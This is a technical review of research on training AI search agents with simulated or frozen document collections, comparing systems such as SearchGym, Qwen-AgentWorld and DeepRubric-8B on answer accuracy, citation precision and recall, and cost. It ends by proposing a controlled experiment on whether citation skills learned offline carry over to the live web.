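A model that writes search results on demand may contradict itself from one query to the next. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this by generating the whole collection before training. They started with a knowledge graph, a network of invented people, cities, companies and other entities with defined relations between them. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia article about each of the roughly 3,600 entities, and each article received its own made-up address.

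To make sure the agent could find the evidence, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 search queries for each relation in the graph. They kept a relation only if at least five of its queries returned the right article. They then followed chains of up to 12 relations to produce over 41,000 questions. Generating the articles and questions cost $50.

The agent can search for snippets or open an article, and its reward measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one. It trains first on simple chains, then on questions that combine several. Since the entities are invented, the agent can't answer from memory.

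An invented world also keeps the answers from going out of date. Zhang and colleagues had a language model audit Search-R1's training questions, and it flagged about 21% as faulty, mostly because the answer had changed. For one question, about the Indian economy's rank by size, the reference answer is "seventh", so an agent that correctly reports a newer figure loses the reward.

After training, the 7B agent searched the live web to answer questions from two difficult benchmarks. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

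| Agent, 7B | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | 42.72 | 49.00 | 3.71 | 0.90 |
| ASearcher, trained on live search | 38.83 | 32.00 | 5.92 | 0.07 |
| ASearcher, trained on local search | 26.21 | 43.00 | 7.03 | 0.03 |

Training SearchGym's agent incurred no search fees, compared with more than $500 for a live run. The agent beat the live-trained ASearcher by 3.89 points on GAIA and 17.00 on xbench-DeepSearch. The GAIA gain is only four of 103 questions, but the xbench-DeepSearch gain is too large to dismiss as luck with the test questions. However, the comparison used ASearcher's published models, which had trained on different questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of simulated search. Such comparisons can also be erratic. Of the two versions of ASearcher, the live-trained one did far better on one benchmark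 and far worse on the other.

After training on invented articles, the SearchGym agent was trained for another 200 steps on Wikipedia, with questions from existing datasets, to adapt it to real documents. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on individual components don't show how much this phase contributed.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: snippets that hold back the answer

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of simulated and live search. It describes language models trained to predict how software environments respond to an agent. For search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One world includes a 2029 ranking of smartphone makers, with real brand names and fictional phone models. The simulator writes search results and pages that fit the database.

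The team invented the facts because a simulator that imitates a real search engine may produce plausible falsehoods about real things, which the agent could later treat as true. Search was also the hardest environment to simulate faithfully. On the team's benchmark of simulation quality, the best model scored 37.8 for search and 70.1 for software tools reached through a standard interface.

The simulator's instructions also say that snippets should "tease information without fully answering". To get the rest, the agent has to open the page.

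The team trained the same 35B model once with this simulator and once with a live search engine. They tested both versions on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent fills a table with facts from the web. Item F1 measures how accurate and complete the individual cells are. After 60 training steps, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Before training | Simulated search | Live search |
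|---|---|---|---|
| Item F1 | 34.0% | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Searches per trajectory | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Pages opened per trajectory | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less, but only the one trained on the simulator learned to read more. The agent trained on real search results learned to skip the page because the snippets often contained enough to answer the question.

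This difference matters for citations because an agent can accurately cite only what it has read. Suppose a snippet reads "tram ridership reached 41 million in 2024", and the operator's page explains that a passenger who changes trams counts twice. An agent that reads only the snippet can support the number but may wrongly describe it as 41 million people. If it opens the page, it can describe the number correctly and cite the explanation.

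A citation reward like DR Tulu's doesn't encourage the agent to open the page, but snippets that leave out the answer do. SearchGym also gives some evidence for letting agents choose what to read. When its search tool returned whole articles automatically, GAIA accuracy fell from 42.7% to 35.9%.

However, the Qwen comparison changed both who wrote the results and how much the snippets revealed. Developers could also shorten a live search engine's snippets, and it's unclear how much of the 4.7-point advantage would then remain. More reading doesn't guarantee accurate citations either. In Onweller and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell steeply when it made as many as 150 tool calls.

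### A false page that earns full marks

Readers normally take a citation to mean that a particular source supports a claim. A judge can compare a claim with the text of a simulated document, but the document has no author, publisher or date that anyone could check, and the comparison doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Simulated search results can contain false details alongside the correct answer, as an example printed by Sun and colleagues shows. Asked who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, ZeroSearch's 14B simulator, which had been told to write useful documents, produced a ranking that correctly placed Tom Dumoulin second but placed Geraint Thomas, the winner, third. The simulator was given the correct answer in its prompt but had to generate the other riders' places itself.

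Suppose four rollouts receive this document and DR Tulu's citation reward scores their reports. Each report contains two claims and cites the document for both. All four correctly state that Dumoulin came second. Two repeat the document's false claim that Thomas finished third, and the other two correctly state from the model's own knowledge that he won.

| Second claim | True? | Supported by the document? | Mean F1 | Citation reward | Advantage |
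|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas finished third | No | Yes | 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 = 1.0 | +1 |
| Thomas won | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7 | −1 |

The false reports earn full marks, and the update pushes the policy away from the true ones. A reward for the final answer wouldn't correct this, because all four reports name the right rider for second place.

The update could also teach the policy the false fact itself. ZeroSearch masks the simulated documents from the loss, as Search-R1 does with its passages, but it doesn't mask the policy's own sentence about Thomas, so the positive advantage makes that sentence more probable. One such case would hardly matter, but a simulator that gets a subject wrong will probably repeat its errors, and training would then reward them many times.

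An agent trained in simulated search could learn a general habit of accepting whatever appears in the results. ZeroSearch's documents carry only labels such as "Doc 2", so the policy gets no practice at checking who published a page or when. Made-up web addresses like SearchGym's let an agent practise formatting web citations, but readers couldn't open them.

### Is fidelity to the text enough?

One reply is that the reward taught the right habit. The two reports that named Thomas as the winner cited a document that contradicted them, and a reader who checked the citation would rightly object. On the live web, an agent that stuck to its sources would usually name the correct winner, because most real pages about the race do. On this view, a citation reward should teach the agent to report its sources accurately, and the search engine has to supply good sources.

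Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this reply in *PhantomEnvironments*. They trained four small models in worlds of fictional people, with articles a program generated from templates. The questions followed chains of family ties and friendships, such as the sister of a parent's friend, and the reward depended only on the answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six existing question sets rose from 25.5 to 48.4.

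Two of those sets contain the same questions about the same network of facts, once with real names and once with invented ones. A model that relies on memory should do better with the real names. Qwen2.5-3B initially scored about 8 points higher with the real names. This gap grew to 11 points after training on Wikipedia questions and disappeared after training in the fictional worlds. The model had apparently learned to take its answers from the documents, as faithful citation requires. Kabra and colleagues ran these tests on prepared collections and did not score citations.

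Their result also suggests that inventing every name is an easy way to avoid the Tour de France problem, because the policy can then learn fidelity without learning falsehoods about real people. Imitating Google risks teaching those falsehoods and has no obvious benefit for citation training.

Citing sources faithfully is not enough when they disagree. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six OpenAI models in invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. In one condition, a single false but plausible article appeared at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could still search freely and several true articles contradicted the false one. The models rarely searched further and remained confident in their wrong answers. Newer models may do better, but a citation reward that checks only whether the cited source supports the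 claim would give full marks to a report that faithfully cites the false article.

SearchGym can't train an agent to handle conflicting sources, because its articles are meant to agree. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting false articles in the training world and including several versions of some documents, such as a study and its later retraction. Its experiments are only planned so far, and its proposed reward has no term for citations.

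In a simulated world with a record of its facts, developers could check whether a claim is true as well as whether the cited text supports it. SearchGym keeps such a record in a graph and Qwen-AgentWorld in databases, so a program could compare each cited claim with the text and then with the record. If an agent accurately cited a planted falsehood, the claim would pass the first check and fail the second. The live web has no comparable record. The second check would cover only recorded facts, though. SearchGym's prompts let the language model add plausible details to its articles, and nothing determines whether those details are true.

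Simulation still can't measure whether a citation works for a reader. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap between simulation and reality as

gap = score in simulation − score on the same measure in reality

A team could calculate this gap for support in the retrieved text by running the agent in both environments. It couldn't do so for support on the live page, because an invented document has no live page.

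### Citation rewards without simulated search

None of the four systems rewarded or tested citations. ZeroSearch and SearchGym rewarded the answer text, SSRL rewarded the answer and its format, and the Qwen team reported only how well its agents filled in tables. Their success on live search therefore shows that agents can learn to find answers by training on invented documents, but not that they would cite real pages accurately.

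Work on citations in 2026 has taken place outside simulated search environments. *Chaining the Evidence* rewards citations, but its agents search the live web. *QUEST* (2026) trains agents on synthetic tasks and includes citation grounding among its tests. Synthetic tasks do not require simulated search, though, because an agent can research an artificial question on real pages.

*STAMP* (2026) uses citations to decide which of an agent's actions deserve credit. A verifier determines which cited documents support the evidence needed for the answer, and the method rewards the search or page visit that first brought up each of those documents. Unlike plain GRPO, this separates good searches from useless ones in the same rollout. The method needs only a record of what the agent saw, so it could also work with simulated search. But it would then credit the query that brought up the false Tour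 de France ranking if the verifier accepted that ranking as evidence.

No published study seems to have trained an agent with a citation reward in simulated search and then checked its citations on the live web. SearchGym would be an easy place to start, because its articles already have addresses that an agent can cite and its graph records which facts are true.

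## DeepRubric: citation rewards on a local corpus, citations tested on the live web

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Minghang Zhu, Chuyang Wei and colleagues trained a research agent, DeepRubric-8B, with a citation reward on a fixed local corpus of real documents, then gave it live search tools and measured its citations. The results are the most direct evidence so far on whether citation habits learned offline carry over to live search. Nobody seems to have run the same test on an agent trained with invented documents.

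### Tasks written from the corpus

The corpus combines a December 2018 dump of Wikipedia with the scientific papers in OpenScholar, an open collection for literature search. Zhu and colleagues wrote their training tasks from these same documents in four stages:

1. A language model turns a topic from the corpus into a broad question.
2. It splits the question into narrower ones, searches the corpus for each and keeps those for which it finds evidence. Repeated splitting produces a tree of about 54 questions, 39 of which have no further branches.
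3. The model picks about five of those 39, merges them into one research question and writes about seven scoring criteria. More than half of the criteria check specific facts and come with supporting passages. The rest check reasoning, such as a comparison.
4. GPT-5.1 checks whether the question, criteria and evidence fit together. It revised 91.5% of the tasks and rejected 7.9%, which left 9,064.

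Because the evidence came before the criteria, the corpus should contain support for whatever they require. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) suggests this coverage matters a great deal. In about 100 training runs on local corpora, the search environment affected final performance more than the training algorithm or its settings did, and gaps in the corpus could cause training to reward guessing.

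The criteria also provide a partial check on whether claims are true, which a citation reward lacks. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible false ones. The original report outscored the falsified one in 93.9% of pairs when the criteria came from the evidence trees, and in 86.8% when they were written from the question and a fresh search. A report that faithfully cites a misleading passage can therefore still lose points if one of the criteria covers that fact.

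### A reward that needs no web access

Training started with 200 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, which taught Qwen3-8B the format of tool calls and citations. Reinforcement learning followed, with 140 GRPO steps of 64 questions and eight rollouts each, or 71,680 rollouts. The policy had three local tools: a Wikipedia search, a reader for whole Wikipedia articles and a search of the OpenScholar papers. The reward for a report was

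R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation + 0.1 × search

The rubric term is the weighted average score on the task's criteria. The search term reaches its maximum at six tool calls.

The citation term adapts DR Tulu's formula, with one substantial change. DR Tulu gives 40% of its citation reward for using real snippet IDs, however few. DeepRubric-8B earns that 40% in full only if it cites at least six different snippets, spreads them across the report and attaches each to more than a few words. This makes it harder to score well with one safe citation, but it also rewards the agent for finding six sources when two would be enough.

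Content still counts for more than citations. A drop of 0.3 in a report's citation reward lowers its total by 0.06, which a gain of 0.12 on the rubric offsets.

An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, judged both the criteria and the citations. The search results, page text and judge's evidence for any given query and report therefore stayed the same throughout training.

### Citation scores with live search

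For the tests, Zhu and colleagues replaced the local tools with Google search, the page reader Jina and Google Scholar. They measured citations on ScholarQA-CS2, the 100 questions that DR Tulu's developers also used. The table compares their results with those of DR Tulu, which was trained with live search. The scores for DR Tulu's final version come from Shao and colleagues.

| Agent, tested with live search | Citation precision | Citation recall |
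|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DeepRubric-8B, demonstrations only | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric-8B, 75 steps offline | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric-8B, 140 steps offline | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, demonstrations only | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps live | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps live | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu, 4,000 steps live | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Reinforcement learning on the local corpus raised DeepRubric-8B's precision with live search by 7.6 points and its recall by 10.8. Nearly all the recall gain came in the first 75 steps. These gains are good evidence that something about citing transferred to live search, because the same model was tested before and after training that never used the web.

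The 200 demonstrations seem to have contributed even more, adding 30.2 points of precision and 21.1 of recall. But some of that gain may reflect a change of software. The untrained model's scores are identical to those Shao and colleagues published, so they come from DR Tulu's software, which has its own prompt and paper search.

DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu are best treated as tied. Against the 1,900-step version of DR Tulu, DeepRubric-8B scores 2.9 points higher on precision and 1.5 lower on recall. Against the 1,000-step version, it scores 0.9 higher on precision and 3.9 lower on recall. DR Tulu's own three versions differ by up to 2.0 points in precision and 4.5 in recall, and precision neither rises nor falls consistently across them. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two agents over 100 questions has a standard error of about 2.8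 points.

Those three versions also allow a rough check on DR Tulu's citation reward. The reward was off from step 650 to step 3,350, and citation precision and recall both fell slightly between steps 1,000 and 1,900. By step 4,000, after 650 steps with the reward back on, precision had recovered but recall had fallen further. These results are too mixed to show that the reward helped much.

Human evaluators also saw little difference between the two agents' citations. Zhu and colleagues gave three evaluators 30 pairs of reports without naming the agents. By majority vote, DeepRubric-8B had the better citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu in seven, with 12 ties. If the agents were equally good, DeepRubric-8B would still do at least this well about 24% of the time. Its lead on factual support was somewhat clearer, with 15 wins, seven losses and eight ties.

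### What ScholarQA-CS2 checks

The live tools in this test belong to the agent. The judge doesn't open the cited pages.

*AstaBench* (2025), the benchmark suite that includes ScholarQA-CS2, describes the protocol. Along with its report, an agent submits a quotation from each source it cites. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the claims in the report and compares them with the quotations:

- Citation recall is the average over all claims. A claim scores 1 if its citations fully support it and include at least one supporting quotation, and otherwise 0.
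- Citation precision asks of each citation whether it supports its claim at least partly. A citation scores 1 or 0, and the program averages first within each claim and then across claims.
- If the agent supplies only the title of a source and the judge finds the title convincing, the score is 0.5 instead of 1.

Suppose a report makes two claims. The first cites two papers, one that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant. The second cites one paper that supports only half of it. Precision is 0.5 for the first claim and 1 for the second, an average of 0.75. Recall is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Partial support counts fully towards precision but not towards recall, which helps explain why every agent in the table scores lower on recall than on precision.

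*AstaBench* states that these measures do not verify that a cited paper exists or that the quotation appears in it. Its developers discarded quotations from systems without access to real literature, because those systems would probably invent them and receive inflated scores. DR Tulu's quotations come from its tools, so they are genuine. DeepRubric-8B also cites snippets by ID, so it cannot make up the text.

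The scores therefore measure whether the retrieved text supports the agent's claims. Switching to live tools changed which results the agent got and what the pages said, but the judge read the same text as the agent in both training and testing. An agent could score 91.5 even if half of its links led readers to a paywall. This is plausible for scientific papers, since academic publishers accounted for most of the blocked pages that Rao and colleagues found.

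The protocol does make it less likely that an agent scores well merely because it learned to satisfy the training judge. Its judge and formulas differ from those used in training, where partial support earned half credit and the judge read all the snippets for a claim together.

It is less certain how accurately the benchmark's judge assesses individual citations. *AstaBench* compared its scores with experts' rankings of whole reports. Where the experts had a clear preference, the overall score agreed with them 68.1% of the time, while the individual measures agreed only 38.7% to 63.5% of the time. But an expert may prefer a report for reasons unrelated to its citations, so these figures are weak evidence for or against the accuracy of the citation scores. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) find that such rankings are best suited to comparing whole systems,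 and conclude that a single measure can be tested reliably only if experts explicitly judge reports on that measure.

### Why the tie doesn't isolate the environment

The two agents started from the same model, but differed in almost everything else:

| | DeepRubric-8B | DR Tulu, 1,900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search in training | Local | Live |
| Demonstrations | 200 | About 16,000 |
| Training questions | Written from the corpus | Mostly from users |
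| Criteria | Fixed before training | Partly rewritten at every step |
| Rollouts | 71,680 | 486,400 |
| Citation reward | All 140 steps | First 650 steps |
| Paper search in the test | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar |

Better criteria could have compensated for a loss from local search, or the extra rollouts could have hidden a disadvantage of live search. The test tools also differed. *DEEPRUBRIC* says that it used the same live tools as earlier work, but DR Tulu searched for papers through Semantic Scholar, which returns whole paragraphs, while DeepRubric-8B used Google Scholar. If Google Scholar's extracts were shorter, DeepRubric-8B would have had more trouble finding full support for a claim, which might account for its slightly lower recall.

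The paper also does not show what the citation reward contributed. Its ablations, in which the developers remove or replace one component at a time, vary only how they wrote or revised the criteria. All variants trained for 75 steps with the local tools and the citation reward. The citation reward is a plausible cause of the gains made after training on the demonstrations, but so are the format term, which also rewards including citations, and the criteria, since an agent that finds better evidence has more to cite.

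Zhu and colleagues also report no citation scores for the trained agent with its local tools, so the 91.5 with live search could be a drop from, say, 97, or no drop at all. The results show good citation accuracy with live search after offline training, but not how much accuracy, if any, was lost in the switch.

The citation results also come from a fairly easy test, since moving from OpenScholar to Google Scholar only replaces one set of scientific papers with a larger one. Moving from a Wikipedia dump to ordinary websites is a bigger step, because websites have outdated figures, cookie notices and uneven quality, and the paper reports no citation scores for it. On the general questions of DeepResearchBench, DeepRubric-8B scored 43.6 and DR Tulu 43.4, but those scores leave out citations. DeepRubric-8B did better than DR Tulu even on finance and business questions, 45.1 to 41.9, so it can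 evidently write a decent report from general web pages, but it is unknown whether those pages support its sentences. This would be easy to test, because DeepResearchBench has its own measures of citation precision and recall, according to Hwang and colleagues' overview of such benchmarks.

### Where the savings come from

DeepRubric-8B averaged 68.3 over three benchmarks after about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, while DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after about 9,700. Zhu and colleagues put DeepRubric-8B's total cost at about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu.

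Zhu and colleagues split the reduction in GPU-hours into two factors. The first is that DeepRubric-8B needed 6.8 times fewer rollouts than DR Tulu, which they attribute to how they built the tasks and criteria. The second is that each rollout took less GPU time. Dividing the hours by the rollouts gives about 38 GPU-seconds per rollout for DeepRubric-8B and 72 for DR Tulu, a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the two factors gives the overall reduction of about 13 times. Zhu and colleagues attribute the second factor to local retrieval, which removes the wait for outside services, and to different hardware. However, their A100 processors are older and slower than DR Tulu's H100s, so the reduction per rollout would probably be larger on equal hardware.

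Freezing the web could have reduced the number of rollouts needed as well as the cost of each, because a fixed corpus takes some of the luck out of comparing rollouts and each comparison then teaches the policy more. So the need for fewer rollouts doesn't establish that most of the saving has nothing to do with freezing the web, as this account holds. In the paper's ablations, the new criteria beat two alternatives by 2.3 to 3.8 points after equal training, but the ablations didn't measure how many rollouts the criteria saved. DeepRubric-8B also trained with twice DR Tulu's learning rate and without its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and either difference could speed up learning. Zhu and colleagues give credit to the data construction as a whole, including the local corpus, rather than to the criteria alone.

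Local search also saved money. At six searches per rollout, the run would have made about 430,000 searches. These would have cost about $430 at $1 per thousand, or $2,150 at Brave's price, which is more than the rest of the budget.

The number of tasks, rather than the closed corpus, limited the gains from longer training. Training for twice as long on the original tasks lowered the ScholarQA-CS2 score from 86.0 to 84.5. But when Zhu and colleagues wrote another 9,000 tasks from the same documents, the longer run reached 86.3, and the average over three benchmarks rose to 69.4.

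### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train one model twice, once on a local corpus and once with live tools, using the same demonstrations, tasks, criteria, reward and number of rollouts. Both versions would then answer the same new questions with the same live tools. For every citation, the developers would save the text the agent saw. A judge would score the claim against that text, the live page on the same day, and the live page months later.

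Suppose the results for citation precision looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training | Stored text | Live page, same day | Live page, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local corpus | 90 | 80 | 68 |
| Live web | 90 | 84 | 78 |

Both agents would be equally faithful to what they read, so fidelity would have transferred completely. But the offline agent's citations would lose 10 points when the judge opened the pages and 12 more within a year, compared with 6 and 6 for the other agent. The offline agent would have learned to report sources accurately without learning which sources open and last. An agent trained on the live web has at least some chance to learn this, because pages that fail to load during a rollout give it nothing to cite.

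Several details would decide whether such a result could be trusted:

- The local corpus should be a crawl snapshot with real addresses, and should contain the evidence for the training tasks. Otherwise the offline agent would suffer from gaps in the corpus and not from the freezing.
- The test should include general questions and facts that change, as well as scientific papers.
- The developers should count blocked pages separately from pages that open but don't support the claim.
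- Both agents should also take the test with the local tools, which would reveal how much each loses or gains from the switch.
- A second pair of runs without the citation reward would show whether the reward causes any of the improvement.

The test also needs enough questions to detect a small loss. In the controlled comparisons, training without live search lowered answer accuracy by about two points. A loss of that size would be too small to detect with 100 test questions, given the standard error of 2.8 points estimated above. With 1,600 questions, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. More questions wouldn't reduce the random variation between training runs, so each version would need to be trained perhaps three times.

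*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) offers a model for the stored half of the test. Its tasks come from 63 recent scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's title and abstract as its question and should cite the works that the paper cites, 17.7 on average. All 1,062 documents are in one snapshot with a content hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the collection. Since the snapshot contains every expected source, a missing citation means that the agent either failed to find the source or chose not to cite it.

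No 2026 study seems to come closer to the full experiment than *DeepRubric*. Zhang and colleagues compared SearchGym's offline agent with a live-trained one, but only on answer accuracy. *CORE* (2026), which improves how an agent selects passages, leaves live search and open-ended reports to future work. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* used only local corpora in its runs because web search services were too expensive.

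Six runs, three offline and three live, would cost far less than a hundred, though. If live tools doubled the GPU time per rollout, six runs of DeepRubric-8B's length would take about 6,750 GPU-hours. That would cost about $13,500 at $2 per GPU-hour, the approximate price implied by Zhu and colleagues' budget. The searches would add between $1,300 and $6,500, bringing the total to between $15,000 and $20,000, less than the estimated cost of training DR Tulu once.

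Part of the answer requires no training. *DEEPRUBRIC* lists its model, data and code as open, so anyone could run DeepRubric-8B on the same questions with its local tools and with live ones, then compare the citation scores. Fetching the cited pages on the day of the live run and again a year later would require little extra work beyond running the judge on them.
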